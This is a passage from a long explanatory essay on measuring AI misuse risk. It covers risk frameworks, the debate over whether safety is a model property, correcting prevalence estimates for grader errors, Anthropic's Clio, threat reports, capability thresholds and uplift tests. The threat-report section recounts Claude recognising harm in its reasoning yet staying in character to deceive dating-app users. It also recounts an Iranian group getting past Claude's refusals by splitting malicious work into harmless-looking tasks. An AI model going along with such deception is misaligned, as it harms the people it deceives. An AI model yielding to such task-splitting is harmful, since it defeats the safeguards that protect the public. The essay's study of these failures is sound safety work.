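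The three layers describe where to look for evidence, so they do not match the three causes. User behaviour and product design both fall largely under human interaction. A developer who found a problem there would still need to work out whether the users or the app had changed.

According to NIST, some risks come from the design, training or operation of the model, many from human behaviour, and others from the interaction between a person and an AI system. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping its 12 risks under technical faults, misuse by humans and effects on society. It acknowledges that some risks belong in more than one group, and it lists data privacy in all three.

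In the footnote, NIST puts "Human-AI Configuration", which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement, under misuse by humans. This is questionable because people who grow attached to a chatbot usually mean no harm. A company that took the label literally might look for rule-breaking users when it should be examining how the chatbot talks to people.

The most detailed list is in the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies with the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The safety part, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sorts sources of risk into three groups:

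- capabilities, such as finding software flaws or manipulating people;
- propensities, which are a model's tendencies, such as making things up or discriminating;
- affordances and other sources, which include access to tools, how the company releases the model, the number of users, and the number and motivation of people who might misuse it.

The division into users, capability and design leaves out a model's propensities, or tendencies. A chatbot that flatters people too readily has a bad tendency rather than a dangerous ability, and the fault may lie in its training rather than in the app around it. In the formula, such tendencies affect the pass-through rate. The code puts product design and user behaviour together in its third group, although a company would respond to them very differently.

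Companies that sign the code agree to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a range of probabilities and financial losses. They normally set tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must define these tiers by model capabilities, but may also include other measures. A tier based on capability alone would not reflect the 125-fold increase in the image-editor example.

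The code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Sexual images made without consent and harm to public mental health appear only as examples for companies to consider. The code applies to models, not finished products, though companies are supposed to account for the software they expect to build around a model.

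In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) start from what people use the AI for. They point out that the same rate of errors in summaries matters far more for a legal contract than for a film review. They assign risks to six parts of a system: the general field of use, the specific use, the context, the training data, the model and the prompt. They argue that a company can reuse its list of a model's risks when it puts the model to a new use, because those risks stay with the model.

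That is reasonable for a list of risks but not for the numbers attached to them. A company that builds a homework helper on a general model should expect some false answers, but it can't assume they will be as common as they were in tests of the model itself.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The frameworks do not settle how much a developer can learn about safety from the model alone. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast two approaches. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, so a self-driving car's safety depends on road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers who study the most advanced AI models usually look at dangers that could arise in any setting, such as a model explaining how to make a bomb.

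In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The wording is ordinary and the danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

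They apply the same reasoning to disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false would be useful to a propagandist, who could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

Their argument concerns the pass-through rate in the formula. If harmful and innocent requests look the same, no amount of training will let safeguards block one without blocking the other. Even when the two look different, harmful requests may be so rare that most of what the safeguards block is innocent. Suppose the original image editor's safeguards stop 95% of the 20,000 harmful requests but also wrongly stop 1% of the others. They would block 19,000 harmful edits and 99,800 harmless ones each week.

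Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, close to where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links work on phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. They also favour looking for abusive accounts after the fact, because an investigator with hundreds of requests from one account has far more evidence than a model judging a single message.

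They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the context, so models should refuse to make them. They also accept that studying the model makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on bad legal or medical advice. Their argument is mainly about misuse and is weaker for much of the harm that chatbots do to users with no bad intent.

Sexual images of adults were harder to classify. The essay originally listed images made without consent as another exception, but Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person depicted has agreed. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because the public loses much less than it would if chatbots refused to write emails. This seems right for the image editor, and it makes what people lose through wrongful refusals central to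 the decision. A safeguard in the model can be a good choice even when the model lacks the context to judge each case correctly.

In reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing and training models is useful but not enough.

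Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about biological weapons has held up less well. They wrote that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. NIST took a similar view in 2024, citing studies in which AI models gave little help beyond what a search engine offered. By June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had concluded that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means. Such groups may already have the laboratories and materials that Narayanan and Kapoor saw as the main obstacle.

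One good reason to judge the most severe capabilities at the level of the model, even though the product affects the risk, is that the formula can't give a useful estimate for rare disasters. Suppose a chatbot has 10 billion conversations a year, and its developer thinks that somewhere between one in a billion and one in a trillion would help cause a catastrophe. The estimate then runs from ten catastrophes a year to one a century. That range is too wide to base a launch decision on, and the developer can't wait for enough disasters to narrow it.

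A developer can test for a capability without knowing how often people will try to use it. Palia and colleagues argue that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting access, because it shows the capability exists. Measuring how often the model fails would add little to that decision.

The protections around a model are also less permanent than its capabilities. The same model can go into many products, including some that its developer has not thought of. Attackers may find a way around the filters or steal the model and run it without them. The EU code lists both possibilities as sources of risk, and companies that sign it agree to let some outside evaluators test the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that version helps show how much harm the model could do if the other protections failed, but not how likely they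 are to fail.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 provide evidence for both sides of the debate. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much. In June, it released one new model as two products. The public got Claude Fable 5, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 routes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is not capable enough to complete the dangerous ones.

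Both products use the same underlying model, so its capabilities can't explain why only one was open to everyone. The products differ in their safeguards and audience, as we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But Anthropic added those safeguards because of what the model could do without them, so it had to assess the model first.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure measures how often the safeguards step in, so it is not a pass-through rate, which would measure how often they miss something. Estimating the product's risk would also require knowing how many sessions involved a harmful request and how many of those requests succeeded.

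## Measuring what users ask for

To find out how many sessions involve a harmful request, a developer has to look at production traffic, the real conversations or requests that a launched product receives. It can't get this number from its own tests because it decides what goes into them. Social platforms estimate how common harmful content is by sampling views, and an AI company can sample messages in much the same way. However, harmful requests are usually so rare that small labelling errors can make the estimate badly wrong.

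### Drawing and labelling a sample

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know what share of its users' messages ask for help with a scam. It would go through these steps:

1. Draw messages at random from everything users sent over a set period, such as a week.
2. Have a grader, usually a language model working from a written policy, label each message as a scam request or not.
3. Compare the grader's labels with careful human labels on a separate set of messages, to learn how often the grader is wrong.
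4. Correct the flagged share for those errors.
5. Calculate an interval that reflects the remaining uncertainty.
6. Repeat the estimate with users as the unit.

The company has to sample messages at random because quicker ways of choosing them miss some kinds of request. If it looked only at messages its filters had flagged, for example, it would find only the kinds of scam that the filters already recognise.

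The grader usually needs to see the conversation around a message. "Make it sound more urgent" is an ordinary request if the user is editing a charity appeal, but a harmful one if the chatbot has just written a fake bank alert.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Two numbers describe how well a grader works. Sensitivity is the share of harmful messages it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless messages it does not flag.

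Say the company samples 100,000 messages and the grader flags 500 of them, or 0.5%. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 99.7%. The flagged messages include some false alarms, and some harmful messages are missing from them. This formula, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests, corrects for both:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

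This gives (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.997 − 1) = 0.002 ÷ 0.797, or about 0.25%. The true prevalence is about half the share of messages the grader flagged. The table breaks down the 100,000 messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 201 | 50 | 251 |
| Harmless | 299 | 99,450 | 99,749 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The grader is right about 99.7% of harmless messages, but these are so much more common that about three in five flags are false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this, in a footnote, to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

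The estimate also needs a confidence interval. If the grader's error rates were known exactly, the 95% interval for the true prevalence would be 0.20% to 0.31%, reflecting only chance variation in the sample. But the company also had to estimate the error rates, which can add much more uncertainty. If the grader wrongly flagged three of the 1,000 harmless messages used to measure its specificity, its true rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The grader flagged 0.5% of the sample, which is within that range, so every flag could be a false alarm, and the company couldn't rule out that nobody had asked for help with a scam.

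A larger test set of 75,000 harmless messages would fix this, giving an interval for prevalence of about 0.18% to 0.32%, ignoring uncertainty about sensitivity. A company that wants a precise estimate of a rare harm may therefore need to put nearly as much effort into checking its grader as into sampling traffic.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because the company needs messages it already knows are harmful. The easiest to collect are messages an earlier filter caught, and those are probably easy for the grader to detect too. If the grader's real sensitivity were 50% instead of 80%, the corrected prevalence in the example would be 0.40%, not 0.25%.

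### When the sample contains no cases

A large sample can contain no requests of a given kind even when their prevalence is above zero. Suppose the company looks for requests to make a nerve agent and finds none in 100,000 messages after people have checked all the flags. If the prevalence were 0.003%, a sample of that size would contain no cases about 5% of the time, so 0.003% is the 95% upper bound. When a sample contains no cases, dividing three by the number of messages gives the approximate upper bound.

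That bound of 0.003% still allows for up to 3,000 such requests a day on a chatbot that receives 100 million messages daily. It also holds only if the grader would have caught every case. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to nearly 0.004%.

To show that a request is rarer than one in a million, a company would need a random sample of three million messages with no cases. Random sampling therefore gives only a loose upper limit on how common the rarest and most serious requests are, so the company has to search for them deliberately.

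### Counting users as well as messages

These calculations treat each message as a separate draw. That is reasonable if the 100,000 messages come from nearly as many people. If they come from 2,000 people with 50 messages each, one persistent scammer can noticeably change the result, and the interval should be wider.

To estimate the share of users who make harmful requests, the company can sample users at random and examine everything each of them wrote that week. Grading more messages per person creates more chances to flag someone by mistake. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, people send 50 messages a week and the errors are independent, about 0.5% of harmless users will be wrongly flagged at least once. The company should therefore check the grader's accuracy per user, and might require more than one flagged message before it counts someone.

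The share of users who have a crisis also depends on the period measured. If different people have a crisis in different weeks, the share among a year's users will be much higher than the share among a week's users.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published estimates of this kind for ChatGPT in October 2025. They cover users who may be at risk themselves, so they don't measure misuse. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users Altman had announced that month, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* did.

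| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

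For psychosis and mania the definitions match, so comparing the share of users flagged with the share of messages flagged gives a rough idea of how concentrated the problem is. If the average user hypothetically sent 35 messages a week, each flagged user would have sent about five flagged messages. The share of messages is seven times smaller than the share of users, so reporting it alone would make the problem look that much smaller.

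OpenAI says these numbers come from an initial analysis and may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changes. It also warns that future figures may not be comparable with these.

OpenAI gives no uncertainty intervals for the estimates and no error rates for the system that flagged the conversations. It acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but does not say whether it corrected for them. The correction could be large. If the system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users and OpenAI made no adjustment, most of the 0.07% would be false alarms. The system may also miss people in a crisis who do not say so, which would raise the true figure.

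Human experts don't always agree on the right label. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's responses in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. They were assessing responses rather than identifying users in crisis, but both tasks require judgement, and a grader can't be more reliable than the labels used to check it.

The figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are distressed. A flagged message is also not a diagnosis. The figure for emotional attachment comes closer to measuring an effect of the product, because it concerns attachment to ChatGPT itself, but some of those users may have been isolated before they started using it.

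OpenAI has published the share of sensitive requests but not the risk formula's pass-through rate, which here means how often ChatGPT responded badly to those requests. It reported a 65 to 80% reduction in inadequate responses without giving the rates before or after. A 65% cut, the figure for mental health, could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 560,000 people had one such conversation, about 39,000 would have received an inadequate response at the 7% rate and about 3,900 at the 0.7% rate.

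### Finding problems nobody has defined

A grader can only count what its policy describes, so a developer also needs a way to notice uses it has not thought of, preferably without having employees read private chats. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Clio*.

Clio first has a language model summarise each conversation without private details, for example by stating what the user wanted. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and uses these to group similar summaries. The model gives each group a title and description, and sorts the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse. To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

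Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they generated on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy may be lower on real conversations, which are often messier. Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts had asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce search-engine spam, and removed them. Grading a random sample of messages would have missed this, however good the grader,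 because the violation was the coordination between accounts.

Clio can also expose errors in a company's existing filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with a CV, and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as dangerous. They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

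These errors can distort measured trends. If a new fantasy game became popular, the flagged share would rise without any increase in misuse. The correction for false flags would not fix this unless the company remeasured the grader's error rates. The comparison also treats the Claude model's ratings as the truth, so it would not reveal any harm that both the model and the classifiers miss.

Clio's published results cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude's own app. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some API requests, but it excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts stop Anthropic from keeping their data. Clio would therefore miss abuse by an employee or customer of such an organisation.

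Clio can also miss rare requests, because it discards small groups of chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how private information can be extracted from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group small enough to discard. At that threshold, a group of 40 chats about the same poison would not appear in the ordinary view. Removing the minimum group size helps, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is still unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also note that it cannot establish what a user intends or what happens after the chat ends.

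Outside researchers usually can't run such a system on a company's traffic, and public collections of chats are a poor substitute. When Anthropic compared two of them with its own data, it found that one contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, while the other had more conversations that tested models' capabilities and limits. Estimating misuse from the second collection would probably give too high a figure for an ordinary chatbot.

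### What investigators find

AI companies also employ investigators who follow suspicious accounts in detail, and publish some of the cases as threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, propaganda, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common misuse is, but they reveal what message counts would miss.

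In one case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.4 million messages. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money. A grader would probably have rated nearly all the messages harmless. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

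Users can also hide their purpose by dividing up the work. An Iranian group building tools to spy on people in Iran used free accounts under 16 organisations. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. An estimate that classified each message separately would count the openly malicious requests, most of which failed, and miss many of the small ones that succeeded.

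Such cases also undermine estimates by user, because an account is not always one person. The dating studio used many throwaway accounts, so counting accounts would make one offender look like many. Another account, which someone used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, belonged to a reseller. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account and together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

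Some requests remain ambiguous even after a long investigation. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same work could help someone design a paralysing agent. Anthropic concluded that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields. A grader that sees only one message has less information than investigators with access to the whole project, so it has little chance of deciding whether the request is misuse.

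The number of accounts a company bans may be a poor guide to trends. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

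That does not mean cyber misuse of Claude became 1.7 times as common or as dangerous. The 832 accounts were a subset, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what their users had done. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. For example, if automatic filters stopped more of the clumsy attackers early, the accounts left for investigators would look more dangerous even if attackers had not changed.

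There is some evidence of a real shift, though. In the second half of the year, users asked for less help with developing tools and more with tasks that usually come after breaking into a network, such as listing its accounts. Improved detection could also have affected this, but the change is consistent with more attackers using Claude during live operations. Most of the misuse happened outside a chat window, since 80% of the users studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

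### Harm that continues outside the product

A company sees only the part of a malicious operation that passes through its own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use different AI models for different stages. An earlier report with the same title (2025) describes a group, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos it apparently meant to make with other models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but another company would have had to detect any finished videos.

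People may do much of the work of a campaign themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that used a fake research centre. The campaign recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). These researchers, rather than ChatGPT, seem to have produced much of what the centre published, so the chat logs alone would have given a poor idea of the campaign's size or methods.

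The damage is also hard to judge from inside the product, so OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation by how far its content spreads beyond where it started. OpenAI put one operation, which had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data was compromised, in the lowest category. The posts stayed on one platform, and most attracted little or no engagement.

In other cases the harm can continue after the company has acted. Anthropic banned a user who had built a phone surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local AI models rather than Claude, so the ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Anthropic's later traffic would show an end to the misuse even though the surveillance could continue.

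The choice of cases also affects readers' impressions. Besides the October report, OpenAI covered influence operations in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August. These reports show that OpenAI looks for such campaigns and is willing to write about them. They aren't evidence that propaganda is a more common misuse of ChatGPT than, say, harassment of a former partner, which is less likely to get its own report.

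### Collections of reported incidents

Incident collections start with harm that someone noticed and trace it back to the AI product. The best known include the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI incidents monitor. Incident collections can cover products whose developers publish nothing, and harm that no developer could see in its own logs.

Google's *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to use such reports systematically. The researchers searched news sites, blogs and social media for cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and found 191 after removing duplicates and irrelevant ones. They recorded the tactics in each case and, where they could, who was responsible and why.

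In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the tools' existing capabilities, which took little technical skill, rather than attacking the AI system itself. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic. The aim was to influence public opinion in about 27% of cases, to make money from products or services in 21%, and to commit fraud in 18%. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems outside research demonstrations but warned that others might have gone unreported.

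These percentages describe what the press covered. A faked recording of a politician makes the news, but a scam email that a chatbot helped to write looks like any other, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that impersonation may attract more attention than other misuse. The data also come from a time when making a convincing fake video was much harder than it is now.

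A collection of incidents also cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many uses the cases were drawn from. Reports could double in a year because misuse doubled, because twice as many people used the tools, or because journalists took more interest. Like prevalence, a count of cases ignores severity. The 191 cases include a video call with faked colleagues that led a finance worker to transfer $25 million to criminals, which counts the same as a fake photo that fooled few people.

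Collections of reported cases are more useful for deciding what to sample for. A developer that reads about students making nude images of classmates can write a policy for that harm, train a grader to detect it and measure how common it is in its own traffic. But the developer has to check what the collection leaves out. Marchal and colleagues counted only deliberate misuse, so their data would omit the case of a user whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged, even if many newspapers reported it.

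## Measuring what the model could add to serious harm

Developers have no past cases to count for the worst harms an AI model might contribute to, such as an engineered epidemic, so traffic samples and incident reports are little help. They instead measure capability by testing what the model could do for someone trying to cause such harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions for measuring a harm this way. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause it and a test that tracks the risk. It must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

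The last condition explains why problems such as emotional reliance call for a different approach. A company can watch emotional reliance grow in its traffic and adjust the chatbot over several months, but it can't respond to an epidemic that way. In a footnote, OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

### From a threat to a test

A developer starts by describing a threat, including who the attacker is, what they want to do and where they would normally fail. The point of failure matters because a difficult attack has several stages. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of three stages and a 1% chance of completing a fourth. If the stages are independent, the novice has a 0.125% chance of completing the attack. A model that raises the three easier stages to 75% each would increase that chance to 0.42%. A model that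 helps only with the hardest stage, raising it to 20%, would increase it to 2.5%. Testing only the easier stages would miss this larger increase.

The testers then try to get the best performance from the model, a process researchers call elicitation. They turn off the safeguards, since an attacker might get around them, and give the model careful instructions, useful tools and plenty of attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In the history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had led it to substantially underestimate what its models could do.

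A high score does not prove that the model adds much, because the attacker might have got just as far with a search engine. To measure uplift, the developer needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. OpenAI's threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. If the company compared each model only with the one before it, it could miss a large cumulative increase. Five models in a row that each raised a novice's chances by half would together raise them about 7.6-fold.

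A baseline that is updated as new AI models become available is still useful for some decisions, such as whether to release a new model. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same help, holding back the new one prevents little harm. A fixed baseline is better for judging how dangerous AI has become overall.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

The developer then compares the result with its capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 review, counted 12 companies that had published policies for managing severe risks from advanced AI. Every policy covered in the original 2024 edition used capability thresholds.

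The table paraphrases some of three companies' thresholds. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's come from version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong safeguards against misuse before launch, and tighter security |
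| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Filters, controlled exemptions for trusted users, attack testing and security measures |
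| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Similar protections covering more uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | Pose a significant risk that is still below the critical level | Assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Pose a severe risk if the company adds no further protections | The company's most rigorous oversight and safeguards |

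OpenAI's High level covers capabilities that increase an existing danger, and its Critical level covers those that could create an unprecedented one. OpenAI must therefore protect a model at the Critical level during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

Google DeepMind added its lower level in April so that the company would act before a model reached the critical level. The company also raised its security standard to cover threats from insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes.

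Anthropic's thresholds are less fixed. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one, so it asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. It accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would prefer independent bodies to decide. It also separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it won't promise to follow the stricter recommendations if its competitors do not. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the industry moves. As a result, outsiders have fewer firm commitments to hold Anthropic to.

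Test results can also leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. After more tests, it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. This was less than a complete halt, but the framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has decided what safeguards would be adequate.

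Anthropic had similar difficulty judging whether its models could automate AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the usual tools and compare how they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. 76 people had the internet without AI, and the other 77 had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

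Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and could retry a task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

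Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on individual tasks is therefore unlikely, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

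The result for the three core tasks is even less certain because so few people completed them. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial also shows that it is hard to predict where people will fail. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn the skill from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Other tasks were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. A developer that had built its safety tests around growing cells would have tested the wrong stage.

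### A simulated attack on a company network

The strongest recent evidence on cyber capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's range The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted way in.

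The institute then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger defences and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, without human help. The table gives the results, with the times and costs reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

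| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so if the runs were independent, its true success rate on this range is probably at least 78%. The institute also saw the models do original security research, forming and testing their own ideas instead of only applying known techniques. It said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical.

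Two conditions limit what the test can show. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no defenders were watching for or responding to attacks. A real security team might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down, so the test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can break into one. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

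Other features of the range may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Attackers often have more ways into a real company because they can deceive its employees and search more systems for mistakes. But a real company's network is usually bigger, so attackers have more of it to navigate.

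Results also depend on the test. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Zero Energy was not an uplift study, because the institute did not compare the models with human attackers or with people using the models. The fastest single run took five hours, and the range took five months to build. Some news reports mistakenly said that AI had done in five hours what took people five months.

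### What the result means for a consumer product

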